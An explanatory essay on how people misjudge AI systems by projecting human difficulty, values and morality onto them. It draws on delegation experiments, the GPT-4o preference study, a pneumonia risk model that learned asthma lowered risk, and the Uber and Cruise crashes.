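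After 60 rounds of feedback, about a third of the Morgan group handed over a decision that a person should have kept, which was not recorded in the experiment with the self-driving car Iris. They lost only about one answer in 20 by doing so, because Dreyfuss and Raux had chosen success rates that would make over-adoption tempting. The same choice could do far more harm where the AI's failures on easy tasks were dangerous.

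The evidence that the black box made the best choice more common is weaker than the evidence that it reduced over-adoption. In a first round with 309 participants, fewer people used the AI for everything when it was presented as a black box, but the best choice did not become more common. Dreyfuss and Raux suspected that many participants had misjudged which problems people find hard, so they added the labels "grade school" and "high school" in the smaller second round. The improvement appeared only in that round. The phrase "black box" may also have made people warier of the AI in general, as well as less likely to think of it as human. It lowered their initial expectations, but the effect on over-adoption remained after the researchers allowed for this.

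### When a mistake looks absurd

The same habit can turn people away from a useful system. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey finds the prepared question closest to the one a parent asks and displays its prewritten answer, which people have already checked. When Dewey fails, it typically gives a good answer to a different question from the one the parent asked.

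Some of these failures look more human than others. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on whether to install the seat in the front or the back is useless, but a distracted person might have given it. An article about brands of baby food is just as useless, and no person would have made that mistake. The researchers searched real conversations for pairs like this, in which parents asked the same question and got equally unhelpful answers. Other parents rated how helpful each answer was and how likely a reasonable human was to misunderstand the question that way.

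They then showed five conversations to each of 905 people who had young children or were expecting or hoping to have one. The first three answers were helpful and the last two were not. About half the participants saw two understandable failures, and the others saw two absurd ones. Both groups lost confidence in the chatbot after the failures, but the drop was 80 percent larger in the group that saw the absurd ones. When participants could choose a link to either Dewey or a collection of parenting articles, 49 percent of those who had seen understandable failures chose Dewey, compared with 39 percent of those who had seen absurd ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3 percent of the first group and 1.3 percent of the second used it.

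The last result rests on very few people, about 15 in one group and 6 in the other. The difference in the choice of link is more reliable. It is reasonable to think less of a human adviser who answers a question about car seats with a remark about baby food, because it suggests the adviser is confused or not listening. When Dewey does this, it shows only that the matching went wrong, and most of the chatbot's answers are useful. The participants lost the most confidence over absurd mistakes, which were the least likely to hurt them because they are easier to notice. A parent who gets an article about baby food will ask again, but a plausible answer to a slightly different question might mislead them.

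### Is human difficulty a better guide to newer models?

How badly projection misleads people depends on how far a model's difficulties differ from theirs. The GPT-3.5 result, where a task's difficulty for humans did not help people predict the model's performance, seems to be an extreme case. Zhou and colleagues tested 32 models from three families, including GPT-4, on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and text editing. The models generally did worse as tasks became harder for people, but they almost always made some errors even at the lowest levels of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mostly on tasks of medium and high difficulty, with little improvement on easy ones. A user who judged these models by human difficulty would have predicted the overall trend correctly but trusted the models too much on easy tasks.

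Later work on mathematics also finds only a weak link between how hard problems are for people and how hard they are for models. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) uses 339 problems from South Korea's university entrance exam, for which the authorities publish the error rates of hundreds of thousands of students. Across a range of models, these error rates explained 27 percent of the variation in how well the models did on each problem when they had to answer at once, and 18 percent when they could reason at length first. Some pairs of models had nearly the same total score but failed on opposite kinds of problem, with one model missing what students also found hard and the other solving the hardest problems but missing easier ones.

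The best model in that study, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 99.4 percent of the 339 problems, missing about two. On exam mathematics, people who expect an AI to struggle where students struggle would now mostly underestimate it. The same may be true of some word puzzles. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch puzzles with three human judgments each, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5 percent of the 43 puzzles for which all three judgments were wrong. With so few judgments per puzzle, some of those 43 may not have been very hard.

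Models still fail at other puzzles that people do well on. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compared people and models at finding words that fit spelling constraints. About 83 percent of human players found "loll", but the models missed it 98 percent of the time. Puzzle difficulty also seemed more similar between models than between any model and people, although the study measured the two kinds of similarity somewhat differently. If that holds more widely, experience with one language model is a better guide to the next than experience with people. Puzzles and exams can't settle how uneven current models' abilities are in general.

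The length of a model's reasoning can also mislead people. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that when models reason for longer, the length of their reasoning increasingly tracks how hard people find a problem rather than how likely the model is to get it wrong. A user who takes long reasoning as a sign of doubt, as they might with a colleague, would often be mistaken.

These studies measured how machines perform, not what people expect of them. No one seems to have repeated the survey by Vafa and colleagues or the experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux with the models of 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether people who now use AI every day are still as likely to assume that a task is as hard for AI as it is for humans. Long experience might have taught them where AI fails, or the models' fluency might have strengthened the assumption.

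*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) is the most relevant recent experiment on how people carry beliefs about an AI from one kind of task to another. The researchers had 240 Americans work with the same simulated assistant on three tasks in varying order. They scripted its answers to be right 30 percent of the time for spotting grammar errors, 60 percent for planning trips and 90 percent for answering questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants chose to answer themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw the correct solution.

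Participants carried their beliefs about the AI from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher they put the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, their first estimate on the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, they revised their estimates in the right direction after each result, but only about half as far as their own stated starting beliefs implied they should. They were more likely to let the AI answer when they believed it was accurate. Someone who came to the grammar task impressed by the AI's answers about pictures would therefore tend to trust it too much at first and correct this too slowly.

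Biswas and colleagues treat any carryover between the tasks as a departure from rationality, which may be too strict. An assistant that is good at one thing is often better than average at others, and a user with no other information can reasonably take this into account. The scripted assistant was designed to lack that connection. Model B lacked it too, since it could do multivariable calculus but not the simpler kind. Participants who knew more about AI expected slightly higher accuracy from the assistant before they had seen any of its answers.

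## Do people assume that an AI shares their values?

A false belief about what an AI can do eventually shows up in wrong answers. But many decisions people might hand to an AI, such as how much to give to charity or how much risk to take with savings, have no right answer because they depend on what the person wants. Anyone who delegates such a decision has to guess what the AI will choose, and it is easiest to guess from their own preferences.

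The economists Kevin He, Ran Shorrer and Mengjia Xia distinguish two errors people make when guessing what an AI will choose. Anthropomorphic projection means expecting an AI's choices to be closer to the average human's than they are. Self-projection means expecting its choices to resemble one's own. If a generous person and a stingy person each expect the same chatbot to be as generous as they are, at least one of them is wrong.

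### Predicting what GPT-4o would choose

In January 2025, the three economists ran the experiment described in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*. They recruited 300 people in the United States through Prolific and had them make nine economic choices with tokens worth a tenth of a cent each. Participants wagered tokens, shared them with a stranger, chose between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later, and played two strategic games. They then learned that an AI chatbot had been given the same choices on behalf of a human user, and they read the exact instructions it had received. They predicted its average answers and earned 10 cents for each prediction within 10 percent. The economists didn't tell them that the chatbot was GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models.

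One of the games was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 80 tokens, and if both defect, each gets 70. If only one defects, that player gets 90 and the other gets 60. Each player therefore earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Fifty-seven percent of the participants cooperated. On average, participants predicted that the AI would cooperate 51 percent of the time, but GPT-4o did so only 10 percent of the time.

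The study measures anthropomorphic projection with a ratio, r, which is the distance from the average prediction to the average human choice, divided by the sum of that distance and the distance from the average prediction to the AI's choice. It ranges from 0, when predictions match people's choices, to 1, when they match the AI's. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average prediction was 6 points from what people did and 41 points from what GPT-4o did, so r was 0.13. Across the nine tasks, r ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. A second measure, ρ, measures self-projection.

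| Task | People's choice | Prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's choice | r | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Tokens in 60 days that are as good as 150 in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Tokens wagered, out of 100, on a 35% chance to triple them | 32 | 36 | 12 | 0.15 | 0.37 |

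Because r measures distance and ignores direction, it gives the participants slightly too much credit. For the wager in the last row, they expected the AI to bet slightly more than people do, but it bet far less. Their r for this wager is still 0.15.

A low r also does not prove that people thought of the AI as humanlike. Someone with no idea might answer near the middle of the scale, and in several tasks the average human choice was near the middle too. A prediction of 51 percent in the prisoner's dilemma could be little more than a guess. The giving task is better evidence. GPT-4o gave away 49 of its 100 tokens, so a guess in the middle of the scale would have been almost exactly right. People instead predicted 32, which is much closer to the 27 that they themselves gave away.

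### The pull of one's own choice

ρ measures how much participants' predictions of the AI's choice varied with their own choice. In each task everyone was predicting the same number, so their own preferences should have made no difference. The nine values of ρ ranged from 0.15 to 0.49, all clearly above zero. In the giving task ρ was 0.35, so a person who gave 10 more tokens than another predicted that the AI would give 3.5 more. In the prisoner's dilemma, the AI cooperation rate predicted by people who cooperated was 15 percentage points higher than the rate predicted by people who defected.

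Participants seem to have projected a trait, such as generosity, onto the AI rather than just remembering their earlier answers and typing something similar. The experiment tested this with a tenth task, giving away part of 200 tokens, in which participants had to predict the AI's choice without having faced the task themselves. Those who had been generous in the other giving tasks expected the AI to be generous here as well. What they had given out of 100 tokens explained 18 percent of the variation in these predictions, while their choices in the two wagering tasks explained 4 percent or less.

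Familiarity with AI made little difference. Participants who used it at least two days a week had a ρ about 0.06 lower than the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and their predictions were no more accurate. The true reduction could be as large as 0.16, which would be sizable against a typical ρ of 0.4. However, people who had used a text chatbot before projected themselves slightly more than those who had not.

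In September 2025 the economists repeated the experiment with 300 new participants, who predicted the average choices of other people. They projected their own choices onto other people about as strongly as the first group had onto the AI. On average, ρ for the AI was 87 percent of ρ for humans. But the new group's average predictions were more accurate. In the prisoner's dilemma, they predicted that 56 percent of people would cooperate, and 55 percent did. Using oneself as a guide works tolerably well for predicting the average choices of a crowd, since each person is a member of it, but it misled participants when they applied it to GPT-4o.

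### How a better-aligned AI can leave its user worse off

He, Shorrer and Xia built a mathematical model of how projection would affect people who could hand a decision to an AI, which nobody in this experiment did. In one of their examples, a charity asks a person for money. The right gift depends on how effective the charity is, which the donor would have to study its accounts to learn. The donor can give a usual amount without looking, study the accounts, or let an AI choose.

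In the model, the loss from a wrong choice is the square of its distance from the right one, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The right gift varies from charity to charity with a standard deviation of 1, so giving the usual amount produces an average loss of 1. Finding out the right gift and giving it produces a loss of c, which is sometimes high and sometimes low. Suppose that all donors want the same thing and that the AI always misses the right gift by an amount b, its bias. Letting the AI choose then produces a loss of b². A donor who projects expects the AI to miss by only r × b, and so expects a loss of (r × b)².

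With r at 0.5, two versions of the AI compare as follows.

| | AI with a bias of 2.1 | AI with a bias of 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Seems to cost | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Really costs | 4.41 | 3.61 |
| Giving the usual amount costs | 1 | 1 |
| What the donor does | Never uses the AI | Uses it whenever finding out would cost more than 0.90 |

The AI with the smaller bias is better for every charity, yet it does more damage. The donor rejects the worse version because it appears to cost 1.10, more than the 1.00 cost of giving the usual amount. The donor uses the better version because it appears to cost only 0.90, but it really costs 3.61, which is 2.61 more than giving the usual amount. The harm comes entirely from the donor's decision to start delegating. The improvement wouldn't affect someone who knew the true biases, since they would use neither version, and it couldn't hurt a donor who used both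 versions equally often.

This reversal happens only when the AI has become good enough to look worth using but is still worse than the donor's usual habit. With r at 0.5, this covers any bias between 1 and 2. With r at 0.15, close to what the experiment found, the donor would see only about 2 percent of the true cost, and the range would stretch from 1 to almost 7. Once the bias falls below 1, the AI does better than the habit, and projection does less harm because the donor's only mistake is sometimes not finding out when it would have been worth the trouble.

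Self-projection can produce a similar reversal between people. Suppose the AI gives exactly what the average donor would want, but donors differ. A man whose ideal gift is 1.9 above the average loses 3.61 when the AI chooses for him. If ρ is 0.5, he thinks the AI leans halfway toward his own taste, so he expects to lose only 0.90 and often lets it choose. A woman whose ideal is 2.1 above the average expects to lose 1.10 and decides for herself. She ends up better off than he does because her taste is unusual enough to keep her from relying on the AI.

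Donors in the model never find out how much they lost by a bad choice, so they never learn from it. This may be realistic for charity, but it is less realistic for choices whose results people soon see. Another assumption in the model is that people delegate more when they expect the AI to choose well. Biswas and colleagues found this for tasks with correct answers, but their finding is not direct evidence about matters of taste.

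### One model, small stakes

The size of r depends on the AI as much as on the people. The economists also gave the problems to three other models of the time, and the four models' choices varied widely. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o cooperated 10 percent of the time, the smaller GPT-4o-mini 93 percent, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash 50 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro never. Participants had to predict the choices of "an AI chatbot", and no single prediction could have been right for all four. When compared with the other three models, the average prediction was closer to the AI's choice than to people's in 5 of 27 comparisons. For GPT-4o-mini in the giving task, r reached 0.94 because the model happened to give 31 tokens and people had predicted 32.

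All four models are now out of date. GPT-4o had to answer immediately with only a number, whereas many current models reason before they answer. Its instructions contained no information about the user, so it could not adapt its choices to them. An assistant that remembers months of conversation might choose differently for a cautious user than for a bold one, which would give users some reason to expect its choices to match their own. The stakes were also small, at a few cents per task. People might think harder about an AI that managed their savings, though participants who took longer than most to make a prediction projected themselves onto the AI only slightly less.

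He, Shorrer and Xia accept that anthropomorphic projection may shrink if newer models behave more as people expect, but they think self-projection will be harder to remove. Participants with different tastes gave different predictions of the same AI answer, whatever that answer was, so improving the AI would change the answer but not the disagreement. Personal AI assistants may not remove self-projection either, because people project their current tastes even onto their own past and future selves, as a hungry shopper does when filling the cart for the whole week.

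The argument is persuasive about why better models alone would not end self-projection, but weaker on whether users would learn. The participants used AI about two days a week in early 2025 and got no feedback during the experiment, so the experiment could not show what happens to someone who sees an assistant's choices every day. The economists leave open whether self-projection will last.

### Agents built to match their user

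If an AI's preferences are hard to guess, a natural remedy is to give it the user's own. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested two ways of doing this with 267 people in the United States. Each participant chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions telling an AI agent how to choose for them. Each participant had two agents, both running on Claude Opus 4.5. One saw the participant's 13 choices and the other saw the written instructions. The participant and both agents then chose from the same 13 new pairs.

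The agent given two of a participant's past choices matched that person 74 percent of the time, and the agent given written instructions did so 71 percent of the time, so two choices were as informative as everything the participant had written. When participants had to pick one of the two agents to decide for them, they mostly picked the one they believed would match them better, which supports the assumption in the delegation model. But they greatly overestimated how much the agents differed, and they chose the better one no more often than chance.

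People also contribute to the mismatch. Both agents had more trouble predicting the choices of people whose lottery choices more often broke the standard rules of rational choice. Ellis and Huang attribute the mismatch mainly to the difficulty of putting preferences into words. In their example, a traveler asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover. The traveler never mentioned layovers, but a friend running the same errand would probably have guessed that a long one was unwelcome. People who have only delegated errands to other people may not realize that they rely on such guesses.

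Involving users more closely in building their agent can lead them to trust it too much. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, calls this process an "overtrust engine". Fell worked with 12 people in the UK to build agents that would represent them in decisions about household energy. Participants filled in a survey on their values and circumstances, corrected the description an AI wrote from it, and tested and refined the agent in an interview. Most came to feel their agent represented them well, and some felt it expressed their preferences better than they could. Fell then gave the participants and their agents, separately, five new scenarios on matters such as charging electric cars. Their answers only partly agreed, and the agents were more decisive and more alike than the people were.

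Twelve people are too few to show how common this is. Few people have firm views on household energy, so some of the disagreement may reflect participants who had not made up their minds. When people are unsure what they want, an agent's confident account of their wishes may also change what they want. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 participants compared a chart of their values based on their own survey answers with one inferred by a language model. Five preferred the model's version, and 13 left convinced that AI can understand human values. The researchers concluded that the AI had reshaped how participants saw themselves. If so, an AI may produce some of the agreement that a user notices.

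### Does a smarter AI seem more moral?

Lotteries and token games test tastes, but many people would worry more about an AI that disagreed with them on right and wrong. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent of the GPT-4o experiment for moral judgments, asking people to predict an AI's verdicts and comparing their predictions with its actual verdicts. Until recently, researchers did not have a tested questionnaire for how far users feel that an AI shares their values. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents one, developed from the ratings of 607 people. The answers separated into two groups, one about whether a system seems to understand what matters to the user and the other about whether its actions reflect it. So users can distinguish between an AI understanding their values and acting on them, at least when a questionnaire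 asks about each.

People can be careless about inferring an AI's morality from its intelligence. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, ran nine studies with 3,895 people in all to test whether people see a more intelligent AI as more moral. In one study, participants read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. Each started with very low intelligence and became superhumanly intelligent, the AI through a new technique and Tom through a pill. The text defined intelligence as only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they might be. Participants rated moral competence, such as knowing people's moral norms, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid harm.

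Participants expected a more intelligent machine not only to know more about moral norms, which is reasonable, but also to care more about them. Ratings of OmegaAI's moral motivation rose by d = 1.07 after the breakthrough, and trust in it rose by about as much. Ratings of Tom's moral motivation rose by d = 0.56, while trust in Tom did not reliably change. The inference also appeared when different people read about an intelligent and an unintelligent AI, so it does not depend on participants rating the same character twice, which may make them feel that something should have changed.

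Participants judged these invented characters knowing almost nothing about them except how intelligent they were. They still rated humans higher than AI on both moral competence and moral motivation, and one of the pilot studies in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* found that even a highly intelligent AI did not seem more moral than a human. When asked directly, participants expected the leap in intelligence to make OmegaAI both more trustworthy and more dangerous.

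People who infer from an AI's intelligence that it shares their values may be roughly right at the moment. Myers and Everett cite evidence that more capable models agree more with human moral intuitions, but they attribute this largely to the safety training that companies give those models. If so, people who credit the agreement to intelligence are mistaken about its cause, and they would badly misjudge a capable model that had not gone through such training.

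The way a model talks about dilemmas may encourage people to believe that it cares. Harvard's Ash Center describes a study led by Sarah Hubbard in which models expressed anguish over hard choices but made them very consistently. Hubbard warned that such models may earn users' trust "under false pretenses". In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants read justifications for moral and other choices and tried to tell whether a human or a language model had written them. They did better than chance but were right less than 75 percent of the time.

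### How much agreement is there to overestimate?

Whether people overestimate an AI's moral agreement with them also depends on how much they actually agree. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), ten language models and 47 people answered the same questionnaire about values, and the average scores of the two groups were strongly correlated (0.91). But individual people varied widely, while the models fell into two tight clusters. Agreement on a questionnaire also doesn't show that models act on the values they state.

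People with fairly typical values may be quite accurate in assuming that an AI ranks those values in much the same way they do. The assumption fails for people with unusual values, like the man in the charity example whose ideal gift was 1.9 above the average. A high average correlation doesn't show that an AI shares a particular user's values, and self-projection would make it harder for that user to notice a difference.

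A high correlation can also hide disagreement about degree. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that Matthew Grizzard and others compared two OpenAI models' ratings of 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations with the average ratings of 940 people. The two sets of ratings rose and fell together but differed clearly in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. A user who tried a few examples would find the AI agreeing about which acts are wrong, but the difference in degree would matter when a decision required weighing one wrong against another.

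Testing an AI on examples has another weakness. Liu and Moore, in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, found that people trusted an AI's moral verdict more, and were more willing to act on it, when it matched their existing beliefs. Agreement on one case is some evidence of agreement on the next, but several verdicts that nearly everyone agrees with provide little evidence of how an AI would judge a case that divides people.

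### Reluctance to hand over moral decisions

The delegation model predicts that people who overestimate how much an AI agrees with them will delegate too much to it, but many people are reluctant to delegate moral matters. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) asked 302 people about AI in one of two roles, either checking whether others comply with moral rules or making moral decisions itself. Preference for the AI averaged 47 in the checking role and 34 in the deciding role. Of those who considered the checking role, 35 percent mentioned that an AI has no ulterior motives, compared with 18 percent of those who considered the deciding role. Believing that an AI lacks ulterior motives does not require assuming that it has human virtues.

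Some people also explain an AI's moral choices without assuming it has values. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) studied how an AI's answers affect people's moral decisions. One participant suggested that the AI might have an instruction to save as many people as possible "and that is what it has done". The participants did not treat the AI as a final authority on morality, although at least one softened a firm judgment after the AI called the situation ambiguous.

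People may not permit an AI to act even when it shares their values. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people with a standard questionnaire and gave each person three AI advisors for eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for the children. One advisor recommended what the person's values favored, for reasons that appealed to those values. Another made the same recommendation for different reasons. The third appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite course.

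Participants most often chose to ask the third adviser for advice, doing so 40 percent of the time. They may have wanted to be challenged by someone who appealed to their own values. The questionnaire may also have predicted their decisions poorly, since the same value can support either side of a dilemma. For example, a parent who cares most about family could take the promotion because the extra money would help the family.

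Participants then considered new tasks in which an advisor would give advice, draft a message for them to check, or act on their behalf. They turned down all three advisors in 12 percent of cases when the advisor would only give advice, and in 38 percent when the advisor would act on their behalf. Expecting an AI to agree is evidently not enough to make people hand over a decision, so projection probably leads to delegation less readily in matters like these than the delegation model predicts. But participants only imagined the new tasks, and someone who actually has forty unanswered messages has more reason to let an assistant send the replies.

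## What has gone wrong when systems without common sense were in control?

A participant who misjudged GPT-4o in an experiment lost a few cents. Outside the laboratory, people have given machines control of cars and company databases, and a medical project nearly tested one that would help decide which patients needed to be admitted to hospital. Some of these machines lacked knowledge that any adult has. But a bad outcome doesn't prove that anyone projected human understanding onto the machine, because the people in charge may have known its limits and still managed the risk badly.

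### A model that learned that asthma lowers risk

In the mid-1990s a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, described the project and reanalyzed one of its datasets. The dataset contained 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients, such as age, heart rate and laboratory results. About 11 percent of the patients had died.

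The most accurate models were neural networks. The project scored each model by the chance that it gave a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On one dataset, the neural network scored 0.86, while logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted factors, scored 0.77. On the dataset with 14,199 patients, the neural network led by only about 0.02, but it was still a strong candidate for a trial on real patients.

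The project was also testing a method that produced rules people could read, and one of these rules was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. Rich Caruana, who worked on the project, described this in a talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. When the team asked about the rule, the doctors said it was probably a true pattern in the data. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so they had probably admitted these patients at once, often to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. Caruana (2017) later added that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

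An invented example shows why the rule was dangerous even though it was true. Suppose that 30 in 100 pneumonia patients with asthma would die if sent home, but only 5 in 100 die in intensive care, and that 11 in 100 other pneumonia patients die with ordinary treatment. The hospital's records contain only the last two rates, so a model trained on them correctly learns that patients with asthma die less often. But the hospital needs the first rate to decide whom to send home. If it trusts the model and sends patients with asthma home, they lose the treatment that kept their death rate low.

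A standard accuracy test could not have exposed the problem. Researchers would have tested the model on patients left out of its training, but those patients came from the same records and had received the same care, so the asthma rule would have made the model's predictions about them more accurate.

The neural networks had trained on the same data, so the team assumed they had learned the same pattern. The team knew ways to correct this, such as retraining the networks without the asthma patients, but it worried more that they might contain similar patterns that no readable rule had exposed. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive extra care and so appear to be at low risk. The team decided not to use the networks on patients and chose logistic regression instead. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but someone could simply change the weight it gave to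 asthma.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate model that people could still read. Each factor adds to or subtracts from a patient's risk score, and the total converts to a probability of death:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of −2.2 gives a probability of about 10 percent, close to the average, and one more point raises it to about 23 percent. Doctors can look at a graph of each factor's contribution and correct any that make no medical sense. The new model learned the asthma pattern again. It also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as signs of lower risk. The original project had not noticed these two patterns, which may have the same cause as the asthma pattern. The readable model scored 0.857, the best of the methods compared in the 2015 paper, so on this dataset the researchers could find such patterns without giving up accuracy.

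Whether the asthma rule is an error depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022) pointed out that the same model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment. The model had no information about why patients with asthma did well, and its training did not require it to learn why. The doctors could explain this because they knew how hospitals treat patients they are worried about.

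### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing with its own self-driving system killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

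The system sorted the objects it detected into vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles and "other". It then used each object's past positions and a typical goal for its class to predict where it would go. The typical goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, was to continue along the lane. But whenever the system changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's past positions. It also treated anything in the class "other" as stationary.

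The car's sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
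| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The woman was walking across the road the whole time. A person who couldn't tell what she was would still have seen one thing moving steadily from left to right, but each time the software reclassified her, it lost the evidence of that movement and had to start again.

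The system also did not account for people crossing a road away from a crosswalk, and did not assume that crossing was their goal. This alone need not have been fatal, because according to the NTSB, the system could have predicted from her movement that she would cross if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian. It never classified her as one.

The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before braking hard because it was worried about false alarms. The car gave the operator no warning when this delay began. By the time the delay ended, the car could no longer avoid hitting the woman within the braking limit Uber had set. Uber had designed the car to sound a warning and slow down gradually in that situation. A human driver who can't stop in time brakes hard anyway, because a slower impact does less harm. Uber's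 engineers surely knew this, so leaving out hard braking was a design decision.

Uber was relying on the operator to step in, but she was looking down. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking toward the bottom of the center console, and her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact, looked up about 1 second before it, and began to steer just before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. In a test a few days later, a police officer driving the car at night could see a similarly dressed person near the lane from 637 feet away.

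The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little to prevent the inattention that can set in when a person watches a machine. Other contributing factors were the woman's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

Uber had also removed protections that might have saved her. The previous autumn it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system on, using 20 variations in how the woman walked. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations were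 Volvo's own and assumed perfect sensors, but the NTSB cites independent track tests that support them.

People at Uber knew that pedestrians cross in the middle of the road. The company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators had reported encountering such pedestrians, and it trained operators to watch for them. The software had none of this knowledge. After the crash, Uber programmed the system to treat crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal and to keep an object's past positions when its class changed. In Uber's simulation, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Engineers can evidently add a piece of everyday knowledge once they know it is missing, but in this case they did so only after someone had died.

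### The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi and a human-driven Nissan pulled away side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A woman was crossing ahead of them against the signal. She had passed the taxi's lane but had to stop in the Nissan's lane because of oncoming traffic. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the taxi, which ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

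The taxi belonged to Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors. Cruise (2024) commissioned and published a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reexamined both from a safety engineer's standpoint. Koopman advised readers to assume that the report and analysis presented the company as favorably as possible, since Cruise wanted to win back public trust.

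Cruise designed the taxi's software to either stop on the spot or pull over after a collision, depending partly on where the car had been hit. The software calculated the point of impact from its latest estimate of the object's position, which was wrong partly because the car's body blocked its laser sensors' view of the woman. It therefore registered a side impact, which called for pulling over to the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane, but its map mislabeled the lane's edge, so the software did not treat the spot as a place to stop.

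The woman's feet and lower legs stayed visible to a camera on the taxi's left side throughout. The software detected her legs briefly but did not classify or track them. The taxi stopped only because her body made one wheel turn differently from the others, which the software treated as a vehicle fault. Otherwise, it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

Any driver would know that a person the car has just hit must still be nearby. Exponent concluded that an alert driver would have realized there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking. Koopman wrote that the taxi behaved as though it were "forgetting" the pedestrian. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so a search for broken parts would not have revealed the problem.

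Cruise's engineers assumed that a car is usually safer at the side of the road than in traffic. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier Cruise cars that blocked streets may have encouraged this design. A driver could have noticed that this case was an exception, but the car was empty. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to it within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Koopman says the company should have made the car wait briefly for them.

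It is less clear whether the taxi should have avoided hitting the woman. Exponent calculated that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided her. Koopman set a higher standard because companies promote these cars as having better sensors and faster reactions than people. Exponent's analysis shows that the taxi could have avoided her completely if it had sent a braking command when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before it hit her, but it sent one about half a second later. Its software had also predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them, but had checked only whether either would get in the taxi's way.

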